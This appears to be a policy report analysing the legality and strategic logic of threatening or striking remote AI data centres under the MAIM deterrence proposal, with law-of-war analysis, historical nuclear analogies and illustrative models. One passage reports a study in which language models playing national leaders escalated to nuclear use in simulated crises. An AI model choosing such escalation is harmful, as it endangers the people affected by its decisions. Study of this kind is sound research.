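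Workers on the site count as civilians too, unless they are directly participating in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an aggressive adversary could claim that engineers who refine AI models for choosing military targets are doing so. Under the ICRC's criteria for direct participation, a person's acts must be likely to cause military harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to help one side against the other. Guards, electricians and builders would not normally meet these criteria. This matters most at remote sites, where staff make up most of the people a strike would kill. An attacker who wrongly treated them all as combatants could put the expected civilian toll of the immediate blast close to zero.

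The law on indirect harm is less settled. Klonowska and Schmitt write that attackers must count foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage caused by lost services, for example when patients lose critical medical care. Inconvenience does not count, so people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts would not count unless they went hungry as a result. Lawyers disagree about whether it is harm when a system simply stops working, and about whether data is an "object". UNIDIR's *International Humanitarian Law Cyber Operations Divergent Interpretations* (2026) distinguishes restrictive from expansive national positions on data. On the restrictive view, the permanent loss of records by Amazon's customers in Bahrain would not in itself count.

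The United States and Israel also disagree with the ICRC about buildings with both military and civilian users. They hold that when such a building cannot be attacked in parts, all of it is a military objective, so an attacker need not weigh damage to the civilian servers inside. The ICRC holds that the attacker must. Both sides count harm to civilians inside. Moving a shared site to the countryside therefore reduces the harm to neighbours that an attacker must weigh, but does not change how much the harm to its customers counts.

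### What attackers and defenders must do to protect civilians

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. Under the ICRC's approach to shared buildings, they should also disable the military servers by hacking rather than bombing if hacking would work as well.

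Under the same article, an attacker that could gain a similar military advantage from several objectives must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If a country trained its military AI at two comparable campuses, one in a suburb and one in a desert, its enemy would have a legal reason to bomb the desert campus. The rule would also give the attacker a useful public justification, though the United States has disputed that it is customary law.

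Under Article 58, parties to a conflict must also avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) compares a military data centre to a munitions factory, which a state should not put among houses. Remote siting is therefore close to a legal duty for data centres that serve armed forces, but not for ordinary commercial ones, which are not military objectives.

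Building a data centre in a remote place would not by itself satisfy Article 58 if military and hospital systems shared the building. Moffet and Travers want states to physically separate civilian and military data centres, but UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires this. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, but one is served from Des Moines, a state capital, so a data centre kept separate from civilian computing can still be near civilians. Hickey and colleagues say many technology companies cannot yet separate military from civilian work. They also warn that if the two are separated only virtually, on shared machines, the whole building is still open to the claim that it serves the military.

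Article 51(7) forbids states to use the presence of civilians to shield a place from attack. The objection to remote siting treats nearby civilians as a source of protection. It may be right about how attackers behave, but a government that kept a military data centre in a suburb for that protection would be breaking the law. A company that chose the suburb for its power lines would not, because shielding depends on intent. In either case the attacker would have to take care to spare the civilians, since one side's violation does not release the other from its duties.

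### Two cases

The table applies these rules to a commercial cloud site that an army may also be using, and to a finished remote campus that trains advanced AI for few outside customers.

| Legal test | Shared cloud site, in wartime | Remote training campus, in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Right to use force | Depends on who started the war and on the host country's part in it | Almost certainly none |
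| Military objective | Yes, if the military uses the site or is almost certain to | Doubtful without firm military plans for the model |
| Excessive civilian harm | Possibly, if people would die from lost services | Probably not |
| Precautions | Hard to meet, because outsiders cannot see who uses the site | Easier to meet, because there are fewer users and a warning could clear the site |

A country at war may store its military data in a country that has no part in the war. Israel's military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off a military intelligence unit's access in 2025. An enemy of Israel might have considered those servers useful to Israel's military, but bombing them would have meant using force against the Netherlands.

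A strike on a remote campus is easiest to justify under the rules protecting civilians and hardest to justify under the rules on when a state may use force. Having few neighbours does not make up for the absence of an armed attack or Security Council approval, and the United States and China can each veto any resolution against themselves. If the two countries were already at war and the campus was fine-tuning models for the front, a strike might well be lawful, possibly because the campus was remote. Remote siting therefore makes the most legal difference during a war, but MAIM is meant to work before one starts.

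### The dispute over the 2026 strikes

Legal writers agree that no public evidence shows that Amazon's sites in the Gulf were doing military work, but they draw different conclusions from that. Moffet and Travers call Iran's attacks "likely war crimes". Buzatu says the public record does not establish that they were lawful. Klonowska and Schmitt think the attacks broke the law if the sites had no present or almost certain military use, but say outsiders lack the facts to reach a definitive verdict. Iran has claimed that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

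Klonowska and Schmitt seem to have the stronger argument. An attacker has to identify a data centre's role in supporting the enemy before it attacks, and Iranian state television said the attacks were meant "to identify" that role. Iran may have had evidence that it did not publish, but the strikes were probably unlawful. Whether they were war crimes also depends on what the commanders knew and intended.

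There is a deeper disagreement about whether an attack would have been lawful if the American military had been using the sites. Moffet and Travers think it might still have been indiscriminate, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers in a shared building. They rely partly on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. But the passage they cite deals with a cyberattack where the attacker could have used a more focused cyber weapon, so it is weak support for a rule about drones. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that on the dominant view the whole building can become a military objective. Moffet and Travers's argument is stronger where they point out that some data centres help to run water supplies and desalination plants, since objects indispensable to civilians' survival have special protection.

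UNIDIR holds that copies of data held elsewhere must not count when judging the advantage of destroying a data centre. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that backups do not stop a site from being a military objective, but they would count them when weighing the advantage against civilian harm, because destroying one copy of the data achieves little. Under their approach, destroying a campus that holds most of a country's training chips could justify more civilian harm than destroying a cloud site whose work can move to another region.

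The American and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran have had less scrutiny. Moffet and Travers, like Hickey and colleagues, describe strikes on at least two of them on 5 March as a response to the attack on Amazon. If so, Iran's attack did lead to retaliation in kind. Retaliation would not have made a civilian data centre a lawful target, and the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, although neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. Moffet and Travers find too little information to judge these strikes. Whether the later strike on Bank Sepah, which handled soldiers' pay, was lawful depends on the dispute about targets that sustain a war. An American lawyer could argue that an army needs wages as it needs fuel, but a lawyer who wanted a closer connection to the fighting might disagree.

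### How much legal review restrains governments

Military lawyers can stop or change a strike only if they have time to examine it. American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, with AI helping to find and rank them. Buzatu calculates that reviewing even half that number, at 15 to 30 minutes each, would take 125 to 250 hours, or 16 to 32 people working eight-hour shifts. Public reports describe no review on that scale. One may have gone unreported, but given these figures it is hard to assume that each target was judged carefully.

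A government would plan a strike on a rival's main training campus for weeks or months, so it would have time to consult lawyers, but its leaders might not listen to them. On 2 March 2026 US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already removed senior military lawyers he saw as obstacles, complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Leaders are also unlikely to worry much about punishment, because the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Iran have not joined the International Criminal Court, and the permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves.

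Military lawyers routinely weigh the civilian harm expected from an attack against its expected advantage, and an attack on a remote data centre is more likely to pass this review because fewer civilians are nearby. The remaining legal obstacle is the rule against starting a war, which is probably where the law is weakest. The head of government and a few advisers decide whether that rule applies, and if they want to attack, they can usually find a lawyer willing to call the threat imminent. Law can still have some effect through allies who refuse to help with an illegal attack, or through officials who use a legal objection to support doubts they already have.

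## Whether a threat must be cheap to carry out to be believed

Both the objection to remote siting and the reply to it assume that governments take a threat more seriously when the country making it would lose less by carrying it out.

A threat looks like a bluff if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than giving way. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle questioned America's promise to defend Europe with nuclear weapons, asking President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. MIRI calls the means to carry out a threat "capability" and the resolve to do so despite the consequences "will". De Gaulle did not doubt that American missiles worked, but he doubted American will. Remote siting also mainly affects will, since a missile destroys the same chips in a desert as in a suburb.

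Reducing the harm a strike would do to the attacking leader makes the threat more believable only if the leader could bear the harm that remains. In the earlier calculation, a strike did the leader 7.6 units of harm if the data centre was in a city and 5.6 if it was remote. Suppose the rival does not know how much the leader values stopping its project, and thinks any value from 0 to 10 units equally likely. It will put the chance of a strike at 24 per cent for the urban site and 44 per cent for the remote one. But if nuclear retaliation would push the harm well above 10 units, the rival will put the chance at zero for both.

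### Making a costly threat believable

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the modern theory of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He pointed out that a threatener can also make itself believed by making it harder to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and its enemy knows this. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but its soldiers would have died in the attempt, and any president would then have found it hard not to respond.

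In the example above, a public pledge that would leave the leader 2 units worse off if broken makes the threat as believable as moving the data centre does. With the pledge, the leader prefers to strike the urban site whenever stopping the project is worth more than 5.6 units, so the rival again sees a 44 per cent chance of a strike. But a leader who has made no pledge can change course without penalty if the intelligence turns out to be wrong. Because governments know little about each other's AI projects, this is a real advantage of threatening a remote site over making a pledge about an urban one.

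James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, refined the idea in a 1997 article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders can tie their hands, by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to act, or sink costs, by spending money at once on something like mobilising troops. In his model leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Beijing would be tying its hands if it announced that it would bomb any site running an intelligence recursion, and sinking costs if it bought a fleet of conventional missiles able to reach Louisiana.

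Remote siting is unusual because the threatened country pays to make the threat more believable. If building in the desert delays a project by a year, its owner may lose hundreds of millions of dollars so that a foreign government can bomb it with fewer moral qualms. That makes sense only as reassurance, much as medieval rulers handed over hostages to guarantee a treaty. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND says he thinks vulnerability can reassure a rival, but only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to make the vulnerable state keep its commitments.

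A president who might hesitate can also make a threat believable by delegating the decision to someone who will not, as Eisenhower did when he gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. Mueller mentions the extreme version, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine, which retaliates automatically. A system that launched missiles whenever it detected a suspicious training run would make the threat believable, but it would also launch them on every false alarm, and it is hard to imagine a government wanting one.

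Schelling's best-known answer is the "threat that leaves something to chance". No sane leader would deliberately start a nuclear war over a data centre, but a leader might take a step that could start one through accident or panic. Similarly, neither of two climbers roped together near a cliff edge would jump, but either can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge.

Remote siting may weaken this kind of threat. Suppose that a racing state would lose 10 units if it lost its project and 1,000 in a general war. If its rival has a 10 per cent chance of striking an urban site, and one such strike in five leads to general war, racing has an expected loss of 21 units. If the rival is three times as likely to strike a remote site, but only one strike in twenty leads to war, the expected loss is 18. The threat is then three times as believable but deters slightly less. Defenders of remote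 siting want both a more credible threat and a lower risk of escalation, and they may not notice that much of the deterrence came from fear of escalation.

Even a threat that would seriously harm the state carrying it out can be believed without these devices if the stakes are high enough. MAIM's supporters say they are, because a rival's superintelligence could end a state's independence. If Washington thinks Beijing agrees, it will believe a Chinese threat wherever the data centres are. Fearon doubts that the stakes are so high. In the same volume as Mueller, he argues that advanced AI is unlikely to give anyone a reliable way to disarm a nuclear rival, so a country like China could still protect its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If China agreed with him, it would have less reason to risk a war now, and its threats would be less convincing. Mueller answers that leaders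 act on what they expect AI to do, even if they are mistaken.

### Power, interests and reputation

Delaney worries that Washington would ignore a Chinese warning because China has issued so many empty ones. *Calculating Credibility* (2005), by the political scientist Daryl Press, suggests that this record may matter less than people assume. Press compared two explanations of how leaders judge threats. In the first, they look at whether the threatener kept its word in the past. In the second, they look at whether it has the power to carry out this threat with acceptable losses, and whether its interests are worth those losses.

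He examined German assessments of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British assessments of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In his account, power and interests explain these assessments much better than reputation does. From 1958, Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly threatened Western access to Berlin and let his deadlines pass, which ought to have ruined his reputation. Yet American and British officials took his threats increasingly seriously over those years because the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing.

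If Press is right, remote siting should affect a threat's credibility more than speeches do. It reduces the losses and risks of a strike, which is part of what he means by power, and both governments can see where the data centre is. China's old warnings would matter little by comparison.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagree with his conclusion. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), they found that states which back down in one dispute are more likely to face challenges later, and they argue that leaders learn a state's interests partly from its past behaviour. This seems especially relevant to AI. Nobody has yet fought over a training run, so a government judging how much China cares would have little to go on except China's past actions, including any sabotage.

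### The dispute over low-yield nuclear weapons

The closest earlier debate about usable threats was over smaller nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the United States threatened to answer even limited aggression with massive nuclear retaliation. Critics, including Henry Kissinger, thought nobody would believe this threat and called for weapons suited to a limited war. By the early 1970s the United States had more than 7,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe.

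The neutron bomb of the late 1970s raised almost the same question as remote siting. It produced less blast and more radiation than an ordinary warhead of similar size, so NATO could kill Soviet tank crews in West Germany while doing less damage to the towns around them. Supporters argued that Moscow would take a threat more seriously if carrying it out did not destroy the country NATO was defending. Opponents replied that a bomb designed to spare towns would be easier to use. After protests in Europe, President Carter postponed production in 1978. Reagan later had the weapons built but never stationed them in Europe.

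The dispute returned with the W76-2, a warhead for submarine-launched Trident missiles. Outside experts put its yield at about 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's, compared with 90 for the standard version. The Trump administration proposed it in the 2018 nuclear posture review because it feared that Russia, if it were losing a war, might use one small nuclear weapon and expect the United States to give in. The administration argued that a president with only large warheads on submarines might hesitate to reply. It said the new warhead would raise the threshold for nuclear war, because Russia would see that a small attack could bring a small response.

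Critics answered that the United States already had low-yield bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft, so there was no gap to fill. Vipin Narang, then at MIT, pointed out that Russian radar could not tell a Trident with one small warhead from a Trident with several large ones. Joe Biden, campaigning for president in 2019, called the small warhead a bad idea and said that having it would make the country more inclined to use it. The House of Representatives voted to block its deployment, but Congress dropped the ban from the final law, and the Navy deployed the warhead at sea around the end of that year. Biden kept it as president, and his 2022 review described it as an important means of deterring limited nuclear use.

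Supporters did not show that more usable weapons deter better, and critics did not show that such weapons invite use. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon since the W76-2 went to sea, but it had not used one before either. Thousands of small warheads sat in Europe for decades and nobody fired one, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the critics' fear, though the risk of a much larger war may explain the restraint. Survey evidence slightly favours the critics, since Slovic and colleagues found that some people who had otherwise refused to strike chose to do so when offered a less deadly nuclear option.

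Some evidence also suggests that the weapon matters less than the people deciding. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes a war game from the Obama years in which Russia fires a low-yield weapon during a war in the Baltic. One group of senior officials chose a conventional response. Their superiors played the same scenario and chose a nuclear strike on Belarus. Both groups had the same arsenal, and the W76-2 did not yet exist.

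The comparison with threats against data centres also favours the W76-2's critics in one respect. Supporters of the W76-2 wanted a believable reply to a nuclear attack, and making such a reply more usable may discourage an aggressor from starting a war. A state that bombed a data centre under MAIM would be the first to use force, so making its threat more usable helps prevent war only if the rival gives up its project.

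### The victim's threat to retaliate

The country that builds the data centre also makes threats, to deter attacks on its chips, and a remote site makes those threats less credible. Mueller writes that limited threats of punishment need more help to be believed than threats of nuclear war do. One measure he lists is putting assets that an enemy might attack near civilians, so that a strike on them looks more likely to lead to escalation. A government whose citizens have just died will find it hard to do nothing, which is also the logic of the Berlin garrison, and Mueller cites Schelling here.

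Mueller only lists this measure. A government that placed a military data centre among civilians to protect the centre would break the law against using civilians as shields. But his reasoning implies that remote siting makes an attacker's threat more believable and the victim's threat to retaliate less believable. He also warns that even defences that would probably defeat an attack do not discourage one if the attacker would lose little enough by trying.

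The United States could make its threats believable without depending on civilian deaths by promising responses that it would not mind carrying out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American deterrence posture for AI a significant gap and proposes credible commitments to specific responses, such as economic sanctions. Washington could impose sanctions after an attack on an empty desert campus almost as easily as after one on a suburb. Sanctions might not deter a state that fears for its survival, however. The proposal would keep the detailed plan largely classified and make the public version deliberately less specific. Mueller gives a reason to be less specific in public: a precise red line strengthens a threat but also shows an opponent how close it can safely go.

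### Hendrycks and Khoja's case for graduated threats

Hendrycks and Khoja describe a worried state that begins with mild interference and escalates. They do not claim that a rival would believe a threat of missile strikes from the start. The state risks little by a small act of sabotage, so the rival can easily believe a threat of one, and carrying it out gives the rival evidence that the state is willing to go further. Schelling likewise suggested breaking a large threat into a series of smaller ones. MIRI, which is otherwise critical of MAIM, accepts that an escalation ladder might help a state show its resolve.

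They also think the threats can do some good if the rival keeps racing. The rival would have to spend money and effort on hardening its data centres, which would slow its research. If it refused to negotiate or allow inspections despite repeated sabotage, other states would have ample evidence of hostile intentions before doing anything drastic. They also hope that tying the threat to especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, would push the rival towards safer ones. Their version of MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can agree on a system of verification.

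Moving from cyberattacks to missiles is a very large step, but it is smaller if the missiles kill few people, which is more likely when the data centre is remote. A rival that had already suffered cyberattacks would then find it easier to believe that missiles would come next.

The scheme's weakest assumption is that belief leads to restraint. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had AI language models play the leaders of two states in simulated nuclear crises, and found cases where belief did not have that effect. When two copies of Anthropic's Claude played each other, each had a strong record of doing what it threatened. They used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which were also highly credible, used them by the sixth turn, but their game lasted 40 turns. The paper calls this a "credibility trap", in which each side believes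 the other's threats and escalates anyway. Two pairings of language models are weak evidence of how governments would behave, but they show that a player can believe a threat and respond by hitting first or harder.

### RAND's objections

Critics at RAND think siting is irrelevant because MAIM's threats fail for other reasons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made this case in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, soon after the MAIM proposal appeared, and Mazarr later restated it. Neither the United States nor China, he writes, could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure enough of the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. And a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

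The objection about targets is strong for these two countries. China is far better able to defend itself and hit back than Iran, which has no nuclear weapons and where American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in a day. MIRI adds that the victim of sabotage can often recover. Developers who find that someone has corrupted a training run can return to an earlier saved version, and even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, but both sides kept developing AI, only more slowly. MIRI reports no game in which sabotage or even missile strikes stopped AI development, although it calls the sample limited.

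Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply to the objection that there is no clear threshold. They name the intelligence recursion as a red line and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. The United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. That example gives their claim some support, but perhaps no rival has yet had a good enough reason to try. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would get a plane shot down, so it is presumably more careful.

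The doubt about intelligence is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will show each side what the other is doing, and that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state that cannot tell whether a red line has been crossed needs the information from inspections before it can make a convincing threat. Early sabotage might frighten a rival into being more open, or it might persuade the rival to hide more.

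### Whether siting matters if the threat is doubted for other reasons

To carry out a MAIM threat, a state has to be able to hit enough targets, recognise the right moment and be willing to act. If these conditions are independent, the chance of a strike is the product of their probabilities. Remote siting changes only the probability that the state is willing to act, which was 24 per cent for the urban site and 44 per cent for the remote one in the example at the start of this section. These figures and the others below are invented.

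| Able to hit enough targets | Recognises the moment | Strike on urban site | Strike on remote site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 11% |
| 90% | 80% | 17% | 32% |

If Mazarr is right about the present, the top row is the most accurate, and siting makes almost no difference to whether either superpower believes the other's threats. But MAIM's supporters want to raise the first two figures by keeping each side's projects visible and vulnerable. Siting would matter more as governments adopted more of that programme.

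Siting could also affect the number of targets. Cheap land in places like Richland Parish lets companies build much larger campuses than a city could hold. If they moved a country's training chips from dozens of urban sites to a few large rural ones, an attacker would have fewer places to hit and would kill fewer civilians. A government could avoid this concentration by spreading remote sites out, as the Emirates now plans to do.

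Mazarr's objections also apply less to a threat with a smaller aim. A state that wants only to punish a rival or frighten one host country does not need to stop AI development everywhere or know how close anyone is to superintelligence. Iran threatened one site, Stargate UAE, whose location it had published. The main limit on such a threat is the attacker's fear of the consequences, so the number of people living nearby could matter a good deal.

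Doubts about intelligence and thresholds weaken the case for usable threats more than the objection to it. A threat deters only if the racing state knows what it must not do and believes its rival would notice, whereas a leader may order an attack once convinced, perhaps wrongly, that the moment has come. If the red line is vague and the intelligence poor, building remotely may therefore do little to persuade the racing state to stop, while still making it easier for a mistaken leader to order a strike.

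## When a believable threat becomes a preventive attack

A state that believes a threat may still ignore it if it expects to be attacked even after complying. Deterrence therefore also needs assurance, a promise that a state will be safe if it complies. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* treats this promise as part of the threat. The victim must see the harm as "contingent on his behavior" and know what would prevent it.

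For AI compute, a rival would promise to leave a data centre alone as long as its owner does not cross the red line. Remote siting makes the threat more believable because a strike would have less serious consequences for the attacker. But that also makes it easier to order a strike against an owner that has complied.

### Why governments punish targets that have complied

According to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. He thinks scholars and officials have concentrated on making threats frightening and neglected assurance. American national security strategies published since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

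Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a government takes to make its threat more credible make its promise of restraint less credible. A stronger state, for example, can hurt its target more easily both before and after the target complies. Remote siting should have a similar effect, though here the threatened country causes it by its own choice of site. Scholars have often assumed that a government that has got what it wanted should have no reason to carry out its threat, because punishment harms the punisher too. Pauly thinks this is wrong even when punishment does harm the punisher. If the scholars are right, remote siting still leaves a complying state less protected, because it reduces the harm a strike would do to the attacker.

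A government might punish a complying target to frighten others. In 1975, after Cambodian forces seized the American ship Mayaguez, Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes even once the United States had secured the crew's release. Disputes over other matters can also undo a bargain. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own frozen money. Before Iran had drawn on any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States persuaded Qatar to freeze the money again. China and the United States have disputes over Taiwan, trade and much else, so either government could halt a training run as demanded and still lose its data centres in a crisis over something else.

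Complying can also give away secrets. Saddam Hussein destroyed his weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but admitted only what he thought his enemies already knew, and Iraqi leaders gradually concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Inspectors checking that a laboratory had not begun an intelligence recursion might find a model far more capable than their government had supposed, which would provoke the attack that the owner had let them in to prevent.

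Governments can sometimes overcome these fears. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, American and British officials showed Muammar Qaddafi some of their intelligence about it, so that he knew a confession would tell them little new. In 2011 American and British air power helped to overthrow him. Pauly counts the 2003 deal as evidence that assurance works, but a government considering a similar offer over AI would probably also remember Qaddafi's overthrow.

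### A model of the attacker's decision

The model below separates cases where a strike with smaller downsides for the attacker makes a threat believable from cases where it makes compliance pointless. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and its units are unrelated to those in earlier examples.

- A strike costs the attacker c = r + h. Here r stands for retaliation and other consequences that are the same wherever the data centre is, and h for the civilian harm as the attacker weighs it.
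- For an urban site h is 6, and for a remote site it is 2.
- A strike is worth 10 to the attacker if the rival has crossed the red line, and 4 if it has not.

An attacker gains something even if its rival has complied, because destroying the rival's chips weakens a competitor, and the rival may stop complying later.

Suppose r is 6. The attacker would then lose 12 by striking the urban site, which is more than it could gain, so it never strikes. It would lose 8 by striking the remote site. It would accept that loss to stop a rival that had crossed the line, but not to hit one that had complied. Defenders of remote siting hope for this outcome, since the threat is believable and a rival that complies is safe.

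But the attacker will rarely be certain that the rival has crossed the line. If it puts the probability at p, a strike is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the cost c when p is greater than (c − 4)/6. At a cost of 8, the attacker must be more than 67 per cent sure, and at a cost of 5, only 17 per cent. Below a cost of 4, it would strike even if it knew the rival had not crossed the line.

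| Retaliation and other costs (r) | Certainty needed, urban site | Certainty needed, remote site |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Never strikes | Never strikes |
| 6 | Never strikes | 67% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | Strikes regardless |

The effect of moving the data centre therefore depends heavily on how much retaliation the attacker expects. China and the United States have nuclear weapons pointed at each other, so they presumably belong in the top row, where siting changes nothing. A country without nuclear weapons that hosts someone else's chips is probably nearer the bottom, unless a protector would retaliate on its behalf. If the attacker came to trust its missile defences after the data centre was built, r would fall while the data centre remained at its remote site.

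### Mistaken strikes

How often a complying state gets bombed depends on the quality of the attacker's intelligence. Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is racing. It looks for two independent warning signs, such as a jump in electricity use and the disappearance of senior researchers from conferences. Each sign appears 80 per cent of the time if the rival is racing and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. If both signs appear, the attacker's estimate rises to 80 per cent. If only one appears, the estimate stays at 20 per cent, and if neither does, it falls below 2 per cent.

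| r | Urban site, rival racing | Urban site, rival complying | Remote site, rival racing | Remote site, rival complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 64% | 4% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 96% | 36% |
| 1 | 64% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the chance of a strike. When r is 6, an attacker facing a remote site waits for both signs and seldom hits an innocent rival. When r is 3, the attacker strikes after a single sign, so moving the data centre out of the city raises the chance of an attack on a complying owner from zero to 36 per cent. Compliance still cuts the chance of a strike by 60 percentage points, the same as when r is 6, but few governments would consider themselves safe with a 36 per cent chance of being bombed.

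These figures assume that the attacker's suspicion stays fixed, which understates the case for usable threats. An attacker that saw its threat working would become less suspicious. With a starting suspicion of one in fifty and r at 3, it would again need both signs before striking the remote site, and a complying owner's risk would fall to 4 per cent.

The attacker's reputation could have the same effect. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that credible assurances depend on power and on a reputation for restraint. A government known for attacking states that complied would find later targets harder to persuade. If the attacker lost 3 more units by bombing an innocent rival, it would need to be 44 per cent sure of the rival's guilt at a strike cost of 5, instead of 17 per cent. But it would suffer this loss only if other governments learned that the rival had been innocent,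 and a ruined data centre may leave little evidence of guilt or innocence.

### What the racing state stands to lose

Remote siting also changes how much the threatened state fears an attack. Suppose the state gains 10 from racing if nobody attacks. If its rival attacks, the state loses K, its investment in the site, and D, the harm it suffers from the deaths. If it complies and stays safe, it neither gains nor loses anything. If the chance of a strike is q, racing stops being worthwhile when q exceeds 10/(10 + K + D).

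With K at 5 and D at 5, a 50 per cent chance of a strike is enough to deter. If the site is so remote that D is close to zero, deterrence requires a 67 per cent chance. The attacker is more willing to strike a remote site, but the strike must also be more likely in order to deter, because it does less harm.

Both effects appear in the row of the table where r is 6. At a remote site, the attacker strikes 64 per cent of racing rivals, just under the 67 per cent required to deter them. The rival therefore races and usually gets bombed. At an urban site it would also have raced, but nobody would have attacked it. The objection to remote siting is most persuasive here, because the threat is believable enough to be carried out but still doesn't deter the rival.

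A more expensive campus reverses the result. If K is 20, a 33 per cent chance of a strike deters the rival even if the strike would kill nobody. The rival complies and faces a 4 per cent risk of being struck by mistake. Campuses are becoming more expensive, which strengthens the case for remote siting, although companies are presumably spending more because they expect a larger prize.

A larger K strengthens deterrence only if complying saves the investment. Rehman and his colleagues at RAND objected that a state which stops loses its programme anyway. If complying meant abandoning the campus, the racing state would lose K either way, and with no deaths to fear it would always do at least as well by carrying on. Deterrence at a remote site therefore depends on letting a complying owner keep its chips and use them for ordinary AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to distinguish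 destabilising projects from acceptable uses, and their scheme could meet this condition if governments were able to do so. If they were not, a strike would be equally likely whatever the rival did, and the rival would always do better by racing.

The racing state may also have its own reasons to slow down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a cautious and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for people in most or all cognitive work. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the dangers they see in rushing. When the dangers look larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to go slowly is more stable. In the terms used here, a government that feared losing control of its own AI might value racing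 at 4 instead of 10. At a remote site, with K at 5, the chance of a strike needed to deter it would then fall from 67 to 44 per cent.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the simplest version each does best by sabotaging the other. Allowing for preemptive strikes makes the competition less stable, while including shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control can make cooperation possible.

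### Fear of a shift in power

So far, this report has set the attacker's gain at 10 without explaining why stopping a rival would be worth that much. Theories of preventive war offer an explanation. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states may fight because neither can rely on the other's promises about the future, and Robert Powell later developed the argument for cases where power is shifting.

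Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100. One has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 30 per cent next year, and it would lose 10 by fighting in either year. It can expect 60 from fighting now and 20 from fighting next year. Its rival could promise to hand over 65 next year, which both would prefer to a war. But once the rival is stronger, it has no reason to give more than about 20, and the declining state knows this. The declining state may fight now even though it knows exactly what its rival wants and can do, so better intelligence would not be enough to prevent the war.

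Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, writes that even a limited shift in power can provoke an attack if it takes the rival across an important military threshold. He gives nuclear weapons as the clearest example. Superintelligence might well be another such threshold.

MAIM therefore relies on two promises that are hard to believe: the builder's promise not to exploit any superintelligence it developed, and the attacker's promise to spare a builder that complied. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, identify two problems with the builder's promise, taking the United States as the builder. The first is a "power shift problem", in which a penalty that looks heavy today might look trivial to a country that superintelligence had made far richer and stronger. The second is a "type shift problem", in which leaders change and so do their aims. The attacker's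 promise also has the type shift problem, since a president who pledged to spare complying data centres could not bind the next president.

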